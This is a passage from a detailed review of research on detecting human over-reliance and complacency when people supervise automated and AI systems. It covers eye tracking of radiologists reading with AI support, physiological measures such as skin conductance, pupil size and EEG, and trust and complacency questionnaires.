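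The cut-offs are rough. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, 2.8 degrees is about three centimetres, so a radiologist studying a nearby rib could count as having fixated the nodule. In a follow-up study, fixations longer than 300 milliseconds improved decisions but not recognition, so some of the misses that Kundel and Nodine attributed to recognition may have been quick decisions.

Software that leaves a cancer unmarked could contribute to any of the three. Seeing no marks, a reader might stop searching early, skim the image, or dismiss a shadow they would otherwise have reported. In the last case, their eye movements could look normal. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software gave a wrong cue. The cue seems to have affected their judgement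 after they had found the mass. The same laboratory saw this effect in some of its experiments but not others.

### A narrower search with better results

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists from ten institutions. Each read 150 examinations, half of them showing cancer, with and without a commercial AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

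| | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy cases cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Breast area covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

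AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Radiologists ranked about 3 in 100 such pairs wrongly with AI, compared with 7 without it. The gains in cancers detected and healthy cases cleared were not statistically significant by themselves.

Coverage, the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, fell by about a seventh when radiologists used AI. Accuracy improved at the same time, so lower coverage does not by itself show over-reliance. The radiologists may just have spent less time looking at healthy tissue.

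Even without AI, radiologists directed their gaze at only about a ninth of the breast. Brunyé and colleagues describe a theory that may explain this, in which experts take in the whole image at a glance, often notice a cancer before they start to search, and then use the search to examine what they noticed. A standard that required radiologists to look directly at every part of the image would classify nearly all of them as complacent.

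In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. This would explain how the AI could change their reading without changing the average time. Reading faster after a low score is also what over-reliance would look like if the score were wrong. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the researchers acknowledged that steering radiologists' eyes towards suspicious areas may raise concerns about automation bias.

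Better average accuracy doesn't rule out over-reliance either. In an invented example, software marks 90 of 100 cancers. Without it, a radiologist finds 72 of those 90 and 8 of the other 10, or 80 in total. With it, they find 84 of the marked cancers but only 4 of the unmarked ones, or 88 in total. They find eight more cancers overall but miss six of the unmarked ones instead of two. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade, but it would still want to know about the four extra misses because a better display or better training might prevent them.

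Results from real screening are compatible with such a trade-off. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 versus 1.76). If radiologists in the trial over-relied on the AI, its benefits apparently offset the harm.

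### A radiologist who followed the boxes

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite change in coverage. In this pilot study, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers simulated an AI by drawing boxes around 96 of the lesions, leaving the other 24 unboxed, and putting a false box on 12 of the 60 healthy images.

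When the box was right, radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. All three radiologists were more accurate on these images.

Coverage fell in the mammography study and rose in this one, while accuracy improved in both. The methods may explain part of the difference. Matsumoto and colleagues measured the area around the whole gaze path, not just around fixations. Their radiologists also first read every image with boxes, then without them at least two weeks later, so they may have searched longer and more widely with boxes partly because the images were new to them.

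The table below shows the results for individual radiologists, which are more informative. The first two rows are derived from the study's accuracy figures. Times and coverage are medians for the correctly boxed lesions, with the value without boxes first.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unboxed lesions found without boxes on display | 14 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
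| The same lesions with boxes on display | 17 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Reading time | 10.2 s → 14.6 s | 4.4 s → 5.2 s | 8.6 s → 13.2 s |
| Lung coverage | 68.0% → 85.5% | 46.8% → 52.9% | 62.4% → 73.9% |

Radiologist 2 found 16 of the unboxed lesions when reading without the boxes and only two when reading with them, a clear case of over-reliance. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes. Yet Radiologist 2's reading time and coverage also rose when the boxes appeared, so checking for a drop in either measure would not have revealed the over-reliance.

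Radiologist 2 had by far the shortest reading times and the lowest coverage, with or without boxes, but three radiologists are too few to show that people who read quickly are more likely to over-rely on AI. The fast reading was also not obviously careless, because Radiologist 2 found more lesions than either colleague when working without boxes, though with more false alarms. The main gaze analysis covered only correctly boxed lesions, so it does not show whether Radiologist 2 never looked at the unboxed ones or looked and dismissed them.

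### Reading time and looking at the software

AI can lengthen reading simply by giving people more to look at. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) recorded dentists' gaze as they searched X-rays for tooth decay. The dentists could switch the AI's marks on and off. They took a median of 109 seconds per image when the AI was available and 87 seconds when it was not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

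The time radiologists spent looking at the panels around the image rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds. They also looked back and forth between the AI's list of findings and the X-ray about 1,800 times over the study. They may have been checking each finding against the image, as a careful supervisor should, or using the list as a guide to where to look. The study did not assess accuracy, so it cannot show which.

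The dentists' use of the switch is easier to interpret. They kept the AI on for only about a quarter of their viewing time, so they mostly looked at the plain image. On average they first turned it on more than 40% of the way through their viewing, which gave them time to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's. A click log could record this use of the switch without an eye tracker.

Outside the laboratory, reading times are even harder to compare, because radiologists may choose when to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists in the German screening programme used a viewer with AI support to read examinations the AI had already labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of times would make their reading with AI look hasty, because they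 used it for the easier cases.

### Gaze on the cancers that AI misses

A better test of over-reliance is to compare how radiologists look at cancers the AI missed when they read with and without its support. Both readings have to include the same cancers, because those the AI misses may be faint and attract less attention anyway. The reading without AI also shows whether radiologists could have found them. If they detect fewer of these cancers with AI support, their gaze can indicate why.

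| Gaze on the missed cancer when the AI is on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer readers look at it | They searched less thoroughly where there was no mark |
| As many readers look at it, but more briefly | They skimmed unmarked areas |
| Readers look at it as often and as long | They took the lack of a mark as evidence that it was harmless |

A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this design. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, and again with a commercial AI system six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

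On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support. That is a large drop for experienced readers, a majority of whom could evidently find most of these cancers on their own. Practice doesn't explain the drop, since reading the same cases a second time should have made detection easier.

The readers' gaze changed much less than their sensitivity. When the AI missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over 25 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. That may be part of the explanation, but such a small change seems unlikely to account for a drop of 32 percentage points in sensitivity.

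Fixations per second is also too broad a measure, because it describes how someone looked at the whole case. Readers could keep the same rate while ignoring the cancer, or lower it while studying the cancer closely. With 14 missed cancers and ten readers, the fall in sensitivity amounts to roughly 45 additional misses. Sorting those into search, recognition and decision misses would test the AI's effect on the readers much more directly.

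Hall reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which favours the researchers' interpretation. If readers had looked less in the second round because they remembered the cases, their gaze should also have changed when the AI was right. However, the evidence for the lower fixation rate is modest (p = 0.03), and the researchers compared more than one gaze measure across several types of case, which increases the risk of a chance finding.

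Changes in gaze should be interpreted alongside known outcomes, as the cases where the AI marked healthy tissue show. Average fixations in these cases were slightly shorter with the AI (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), which the researchers describe as a more superficial review, but readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy woman whose mammogram carried three false marks. Without the AI, six of the ten readers wanted to call her back for more tests, but only two did when they could see its marks. The marks' low suspicion scores (35, 35 and 10 out of 100) may have reassured them.

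AuntMinnie also reports that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. They probably spent some of the extra time inspecting the marks, but heavily marked images may also be harder to read.

In both mammography studies, a far larger share of cases showed cancer than in screening, where at most about one case in 100 shows a malignant tumour. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Brunyé and colleagues cite research in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% as the share of images containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) used eye tracking and an artificial task modelled on mammography to test how this affects the use of CAD. Earlier work with targets in half the images had suggested that people are more likely to miss a target when CAD leaves it unmarked.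 Drew and colleagues found that this effect was larger when targets were rare. Experiments in which half or more of the cases show cancer may therefore understate how much marks elsewhere make radiologists more likely to miss an unmarked cancer.

Whether people became worse at finding targets the software missed depended on how it presented its results. They did not become worse with interactive CAD, which gives its assessment of a spot when the user asks for it. They had to choose where to look before the software could influence them, much as the dentists usually studied the plain X-ray before switching on the AI.

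## Skin conductance, heart rate, pupil size and brain activity

In the British mammography experiment, readers using AI support found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed, yet their eye movements hardly changed. People can look at a task while their attention is elsewhere, so researchers have also looked for physiological signs of inattention. Sweating, heart rate, pupil size and brain activity all vary with alertness and effort, and sensors can record them without interrupting the work.

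Skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch calms it. High arousal means the body is ready to act, whether because of excitement, effort or fear.

### What the sensors record

A skin conductance sensor applies a small voltage between two electrodes, usually on the fingers, and measures the current. Activity in the sympathetic nervous system fills the sweat ducts with salty fluid, which conducts electricity. According to *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection*, sensors can detect this even in the cold, when no sweat is visible. The signal combines a level that drifts over minutes to hours with brief peaks that follow an event by one to five seconds. Movement disturbs the signal, and so do temperature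 and humidity, as *Hypnotic Modulation of Autonomic Nervous System (ANS) Activity* points out. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* notes that electrodes on the fingers generally give a better signal than electrodes on the wrist but are more intrusive to wear.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) picks up the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Sympathetic activity speeds the heart up, and the vagus nerve, part of the parasympathetic branch, slows it down. Heart rate variability describes how much the gaps between beats vary. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, used a common version called RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

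RMSSD = √(mean of (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)²)

Here RRᵢ is the time between one heartbeat and the next. If four successive intervals last 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds, they change by 40, −50 and 40, and the RMSSD is about 44 milliseconds. RMSSD tends to fall when driving becomes more mentally demanding. Physical effort also affects the heart, which makes it hard to compare someone who is steering with someone who is only watching.

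An eye tracker can measure pupil size as well as gaze. Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, usually within a second or so, but they respond much more strongly to light. When a supervisor looks from a dark radar screen to a white document, their pupils will narrow because of the light, not because of a change in effort. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, therefore used pupil readings only from moments when people were looking at the main screen.

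An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp produced by the combined activity of many brain cells, and can follow changes within milliseconds. Researchers often measure the signal's strength in separate frequency bands. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, used four: delta (up to 4 cycles per second), theta (up to 8), alpha (up to 13) and beta (up to 30). Studies have linked theta at the front of the head to mental workload, and stronger alpha to mind wandering. The electrodes also pick up voltages from blinks, eye movements and tense muscles. Akash and colleagues dropped two of their nine electrodes because of eye movements and blinks, and three of their 48 participants because of abnormal recordings.

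### Ten seconds in a ten-minute average

Participants in the 1993 flight simulation had ten seconds to notice a failure. Whether a physiological signal could reveal a lapse that short depends on how much data goes into each reading.

| Measure | Data behind each reading | Share taken up by a ten-second lapse |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, as Akash and colleagues used it | 1 second | 100% |
| Pupil size, as Gouraud and colleagues used it | 10 seconds | Up to 100% |
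| RMSSD, as Lohani and colleagues used it | 1 minute | 17% |
| An average over a ten-minute session | 10 minutes | 1.7% |

If someone's pupils shrink by 5% during a ten-second lapse, their average size over ten minutes falls by less than 0.1%. A change in lighting or a cup of coffee could easily hide a drop that small.

Some measures need long recordings. One popular index of heart rate variability divides the strength of slow rhythms in the heartbeat by the strength of faster ones. A single cycle of the slow rhythms can take 25 seconds (0.04 cycles per second), and a reliable estimate needs several cycles. The index may show that a supervisor was drowsy for half an hour, but not whether they were paying attention when a particular warning appeared.

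Brief peaks in skin conductance are fast enough to follow single events, but it is hard to tell which event caused a peak. If an error appears on the screen and the radio crackles two seconds later, a peak two seconds after that could be a response to either. A missing peak does not prove that the person missed the error, since they may have noticed it and stayed calm.

### Army aviators

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop flight simulator. They responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a target centred and managed fuel. Automation could take over any of these tasks, but scored only about 80 to 85% of the maximum on them. In some sessions it took over by itself, and in others it only suggested doing so. Some sessions also had a panel that explained when and why the automation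 took over or suggested doing so. Each aviator completed one ten-minute session for each combination.

The researchers used heart activity and pupil size, averaged over each session, as measures of workload. They inferred trust from a questionnaire, how much the aviators used the automation, and gaze. For gaze, they assumed that people who trust the automation look less at the tasks it is doing.

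| | No panel, forced takeover | No panel, suggested takeover | Panel, forced takeover | Panel, suggested takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size compared with rest | +10.0% | +8.5% | +5.4% | +5.9% |
| Heart rate variability (slow/fast ratio) compared with rest | −24% | −14% | −13% | −15% |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

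Only the gaze measure showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Aviators watched the automated fuel task more when the automation had taken it over without asking (p = 0.049). The differences in heart rate variability mean little, because individual aviators varied by around 50 percentage points.

Vogl and colleagues conclude from a combined analysis of ten workload measures that the panel increased workload. But the averages they report seem to suggest the opposite. With the panel, the aviators had less dilated pupils and did better at multitasking and at responding to the warning lights. The pupil data therefore do not clearly support the conclusion.

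The study did not test whether aviators caught the automation's mistakes. They may have watched less because of well-placed trust or complacency, and neither the gaze data nor the bodily signals can show which. The automation stepped in based on a computer model of how demanding each combination of tasks was, because the researchers considered it not yet technically feasible to use noisy physiological signals for this purpose.

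### Aggressive and hesitant cars

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded the EEG and gaze of 13 people as they monitored an automated car in a driving simulator (*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*). The car drove normally at first, then aggressively and hesitantly in random order. In the aggressive style it took corners too fast and hit kerbs, and in the hesitant style it braked early and stopped for too long.

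Trust ratings fell significantly after the aggressive drive but not after the hesitant one (p = 0.77). But EEG activity at the front of the head weakened in all four frequency bands during both drives. If weaker activity meant lower trust, the ratings should have fallen both times. The weaker activity may reflect extra effort, surprise or the passage of time, since the normal drive always came first. Li and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

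### Does low arousal mean complacency?

Someone who has stopped following what a machine does has less to react to, so their physiological arousal should fall. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust in automation. *Persona-PhysioSync AV* describes a 2020 study in which passengers trusted human drivers more than automated ones, and their skin conductance was consistent with their trust ratings. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* cites an experiment in which people had a lower heart rate when a Tesla was partly driving itself than when they drove it manually.

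But people also become calmer when a task is easy, when they have practised it, or when they are tired. The same review notes that heart rate drops with drowsiness and over long drives. A supervisor with well-calibrated trust in a dependable machine also has good reason to be calm. Physical activity can further complicate comparisons with manual work. *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving* found that participants had a higher heart rate when they drove manually, but acknowledges that the physical activity of driving may partly explain this.

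The drop in heart rate does not always appear. Lohani and colleagues had 71 people drive four models of car on American motorways, with and without partial automation. Neither heart rate nor RMSSD differed significantly between the two conditions, and a Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no difference. This large study on real roads deserves more weight than most simulator experiments. But all the drivers were new to the technology, a researcher sat beside them, and they had to respond to a vibration on their arm every few seconds. Any of these could have kept them alert. Complacency might appear only after months of uneventful driving.

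Attention can also decline too quickly for fatigue to be the whole explanation. In Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher's *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017), brain responses suggested that drivers paid less attention within minutes of handing over part of the driving. So a low-demand task can reduce attention without tiring anyone, but a general measure of arousal may not distinguish this effect from fatigue.

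High arousal does not guarantee careful supervision either, because it can be a sign of stress. Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, took 37 mostly older people on rides in a small vehicle that the passengers believed was driving itself. The researchers could analyse skin conductance for 30 of them. It stayed high after an unexpected stop but not after a planned one, while trust ratings were high after both. The passengers were probably startled without losing trust in the vehicle, so a system that treated arousal as distrust would have misclassified them.

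These other causes of low arousal could make most alarms false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 supervisors are complacent, and 16 of those 20 have low arousal. Of the 80 who are checking properly, 32 also have low arousal because they find the job easy or slept badly. An alarm for low arousal would flag 48 people, including most of the complacent supervisors, but an employer who treated everyone flagged as complacent would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

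### Wandering minds and smaller pupils

Gouraud and colleagues tried to measure inattention more directly. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot that steered an uncrewed aircraft around obstacles, and had to intervene if the aircraft was about to hit one. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of cases in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, people answered a question on a second screen about whether they had been thinking about the task, something related to it or something else.

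Pupils averaged 3.93 millimetres in the ten seconds before people said they had been focused, and 3.75 millimetres before they said they had been thinking about something unrelated. The researchers excluded periods when people were clicking, so the effort of responding does not explain the difference. This is better evidence than a ten-minute average because it links pupil size to a particular moment.

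But the effect, a standardised difference of 0.30, is too small to show whether a particular person's mind is wandering. If pupil sizes follow a bell curve, a random reading taken during mind wandering would be smaller than one taken during focus only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other studies have found larger pupils during mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that pupils may be smaller when people are lost in thought and larger when something around them is distracting, with the best performance in between. If so, a single cut-off would miss one kind of inattention.

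The experiment also measured trust, which averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale for the more reliable autopilot and 2.93 for the other. People's minds wandered about equally often with both. A supervisor who distrusts a system can therefore still stop paying attention, and a trust questionnaire would not detect this.

### Training a computer to detect trust

Many researchers have trained computers to recognise patterns across several signals. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) describes an early example from 2016, which used EEG and skin conductance to distinguish "trust" from "distrust". Akash and colleagues developed the approach further with 45 participants. Each participant rode in a simulated car whose sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road, pressed "trust" or "distrust", and then learned whether that choice was correct. The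 sensor was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

The researchers cut the recordings into one-second pieces and calculated 149 features of each, such as the energy of the beta band at one electrode. They selected 12 features and trained a separate classifier for each participant. On average, the classifiers labelled 71% of the pieces correctly, but accuracy ranged from 55% for one person to nearly 100% for another. When they chose the features separately for each person, average accuracy rose to 79%.

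These classifiers learned to recognise which block a person was in. The researchers labelled all data from the reliable block "trust" and all data from the faulty block "distrust", whichever button the participant had pressed. The labels were reasonable on average, because a separate group of online participants had mostly responded that way, but they could be wrong for any individual. Since each person completed one block after the other, a classifier could also have succeeded by detecting anything that changed over time, such as growing boredom or a loosening electrode.

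The testing was also lenient, because successive pieces overlapped by half a second and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so a test piece could share half its data with a training piece. They set aside 12 participants to check whether the list of 12 features worked for other people, and accuracy averaged 73%, but each of those participants had a classifier trained on their own data. An employer would therefore have to record every supervisor working with both a good and a bad system before such a classifier could work, and the law may also limit monitoring of staff.

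The experiment also does not measure over-reliance. Participants saw only the sensor's report and could not check the road, so trusting a wrong report did not mean they had failed to check it.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic task, in which twelve people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They could inspect the images behind the system's conclusions. The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, blood oxygen in the brain, gaze and button clicks. Participants repeatedly rated their trust on a slider, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings.

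The model achieved a Q² of 0.64, meaning that it accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings on trials it had not seen. But those trials came from the same 12 people as the training data, and Rindfuss and colleagues say that future work should test the model on new people. The model could also draw on background questionnaires, which may have helped it learn who generally gives high ratings, so the result does not show how much the bodily signals contributed.

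Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, used a version of the same satellite task and modelled trust as developing over time instead of treating each moment separately. Their model's predictions correlated better with trust ratings than those of two simpler models. A model trained to predict trust ratings may be useful when stopping to ask people would disrupt their work. But if the ratings are a poor guide to missed errors, even a model that predicts them perfectly will be an equally poor guide.

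A signal that varies with a system's reliability may not reflect trust. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people used three music recommenders that predicted their taste correctly 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. They trusted the more accurate recommenders more. When a recommendation appeared, theta activity was lowest for the 80% system but did not differ significantly between the other two, and pupil size did not vary with accuracy. Theta may have reflected uncertainty. A recommender that is wrong 80% of the time is quite informative, because people can expect the opposite of what it predicts, and participants seem to have learned to do so.

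### From signals to missed errors

The table shows what each study compared its physiological signals with.

| Study | People | Compared the signals with |
|---|---|---|
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 | Type of display and takeover |
| Li and colleagues | 13 | Driving style and trust ratings |
| Lohani and colleagues | 71 | Manual or partly automated driving |
| Stephenson and colleagues | 30 | Expected or unexpected stop |
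| Gouraud and colleagues | 16 | What people said they were thinking about |
| Akash and colleagues | 45 | Reliable or faulty sensor |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | 12 | Trust ratings |
| Cheung and colleagues | 30 | Accuracy of the recommender |

None of the eight studies links a bodily signal to missed errors. Other researchers may have done so, but these studies give no reason to prefer bodily signals to a questionnaire for predicting who will miss an error. Gouraud and colleagues had suitable data, because their autopilot made mistakes that people had to catch. But the periods they analysed when comparing people's reported state of mind with their errors contained no missed collisions.

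*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* tested a system that adjusts the level of automation using an EEG index of controllers' vigilance. The index declined steadily under full automation. With the adaptive system, controllers performed better and were more engaged. However, they might benefit from having more to do, whatever the EEG shows. A comparison group whose automation was adjusted at random times would show how much the EEG adds.

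A more direct approach would be to measure the brain's response to the error itself. When people watch someone else make a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic wave within a fraction of a second. Cheung and colleagues cite experiments in which part of this wave was smaller when people watched a less reliable or less trusted automated agent. If the wave appeared when supervisors caught a seeded error but not when they looked at one and missed it, it could help identify when supervisors look at an error without noticing it.

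Akash and colleagues point out that researchers have to average such responses over many trials to remove unrelated brain activity. Averaging reduces random noise in proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so if the noise in a single trial is four times as large as the response, it takes 64 trials to reduce it to half the size of the response. At one failure per half-hour session, as in the 1996 flight simulation, that would take 32 hours of supervision, and collecting 64 errors that the person missed would take even longer.

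## What questionnaires capture and how far they agree with behaviour

The trust ratings that some teams tried to predict from bodily signals are an uncertain guide to missed errors, partly because questionnaires about automation cover four different things.

| Kind of self-report | Typical question | When people usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude to automation | Are automated devices more reliable than people? | Before they use the system |
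| Trust in a given system | Is this system dependable? | During or after use |
| Confidence in a result | How sure are you that this diagnosis is right? | After a decision |
| Account of one's own checking | Which readings did you look at? | After a decision or a session |

Without contradicting themselves, someone can report on a questionnaire that they like automation in general, distrust the aid they are using, feel sure that its latest diagnosis is right and skipped half the readings. A researcher who calls all of these answers "trust" will find that trust sometimes predicts missed errors and sometimes doesn't.

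### General attitudes

The best-known questionnaire about complacency, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, measures attitudes. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) describe its development in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They wrote 100 statements about automation, and four readers familiar with aviation incident reports chose 20 of them. Four are unscored fillers. People rate the other 16 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals range from 16 to 80, and a higher total means a greater potential for complacency.

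A typical statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others concern medical scanners, automatic landing systems and video recorders. Some statements favour doing things by hand and are scored in reverse, so agreeing that a card catalogue is more reliable than a computer search earns 2 points, while agreeing that ATMs are safer than tellers earns 4.

None of the published statements is about how carefully people check a machine. Singh and colleagues left this out deliberately, because they saw favourable attitudes as a potential that leads to complacent behaviour only under conditions such as a heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment.

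The 139 students who first completed the scale averaged 57.7 points, or about 3.6 per statement. When 44 of them answered again three months later, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The questionnaire therefore measures something stable, but this study did not compare the scores with how well anyone monitored a machine.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers found a correlation of −0.42 between the score and the detection of automation failures, but only among people with high scores. Attitudes may affect monitoring only when they are quite favourable. But analysing part of a sample separately gives researchers another chance to find a significant result, and a relationship that is significant in one half but not in the other does not prove that the halves differ.

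The scale has also become less internally consistent over time. Singh and colleagues sorted the complacency statements into four groups, which they called confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Each group's internal consistency, a measure of how closely the answers within it go together, was between 0.82 and 0.95. When 475 people answered the 12 published statements online about 25 years later, the values were 0.71, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.34. Some of the statements are about video recorders and card catalogues, which few people were using by then.

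A revised scale drops the named devices and has ten statements in two parts, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about monitoring it (for example, "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time"). The same 475 people also said how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. People who considered monitoring less necessary said they would do less of it (a correlation of −0.38). The original scale hardly predicted their answers (−0.08).

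The original scale correlated at 0.54 with a questionnaire on people's general tendency to trust machines, compared with 0.16 for the new monitoring statements. So the original mostly measures how people feel about technology, and the revision comes closer to measuring complacency as a failure to check. But this evidence comes from comparing one questionnaire with another. People who call monitoring a waste of time unsurprisingly expect to do less of it, and the results do not show that they would miss more errors.

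### Trust in a given system

Most researchers who want to measure trust in a particular system use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". *Positive Bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* (2019) found at least 100 reports that had used the questionnaire unaltered, and evidence that it is skewed towards positive ratings.

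Because of this skew, an average score above the midpoint does not show that people trust a system too much. The skew matters less for comparing individuals, because adding a point to everyone's score would not change their order. It could still make it harder to tell the most trusting people apart if many of them already score near the top of the scale.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, reports that McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested the 12 statements on current AI applications and produced a three-statement version. Ratings on both versions changed when the researchers made the system more or less trustworthy. The short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Relying on a good system is sensible, so an intention to rely does not by itself indicate over-reliance. The review also warns that a trust score alone cannot establish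 good judgement.

Different trust questionnaires may measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the 2000 questionnaire with a newer one by Chancey and colleagues, which asks separately about a system's performance (how well it works), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). They found that the two questionnaires measure distinct things. If experiments disagree about whether trust predicts missed errors, the choice of questionnaire may be part of the reason.

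### Trust ratings and missed errors

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) reported that people detected automation failures less well, but their trust ratings were no higher. If too much trust had caused the misses, the ratings should have risen. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) did find that people with more trust in the automation monitored it less effectively, but only when they pooled data from two experiments.

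Pooling can reveal a real link that is too weak for one small experiment to detect, but it can also create a false one. If the participants in one experiment happened to be more trusting and also had gauges that were harder to read, they would miss more than the participants in the other experiment. The pooled data would then show a link between trust and misses even if trust made no difference within either group.

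*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that compared how much people trusted automation with how much they depended on it. The average correlation across people was quite low. Even so, people in the autopilot experiment by Gouraud and colleagues trusted the more reliable autopilot more. A questionnaire can therefore show that a group has noticed a difference between two systems without identifying which of them will miss an error.

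The most encouraging figures for questionnaires come from the simulated flight task that Skitka describes, in which students followed most of the aid's wrong directives. Afterwards, 39 of them answered questions about the aid and their own work. The table shows how their answers correlated with the number of wrong directives they had followed, and adds the result for the complacency scale. The last column converts each correlation into the probability that a person whose answers put them in the riskier half of the group is also in the half that made more errors. This probability would be 50% by chance, and the conversion assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

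| What people reported | Compared with | Correlation | Chance of being in the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid let them off-load responsibility | Wrong directives followed | 0.66 | 73% |
| The aid made their responses more accurate | Wrong directives followed | 0.59 | 70% |
| How often the aid gave wrong directives | Wrong directives followed | −0.44 | 65% |
| How hard they tried | Wrong directives followed | 0.05 | 52% |
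| Complacency potential (high scorers only) | Failures detected | −0.42 | 64% |

The percentages are approximate because each student could follow at most six wrong directives. With 39 people, the true correlation for off-loading could plausibly be from about 0.44 to 0.81. Even the low end would make off-loading a better predictor than many of the physiological signals have been, because the correlation is with errors people actually missed.

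The more often students thought the aid was wrong, the fewer of its wrong directives they followed, as one would expect. Skitka's summary says the opposite, that the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. That does not fit the table in the same report, which shows a negative correlation between the percentage of directives students estimated were wrong and the errors they made in following them.

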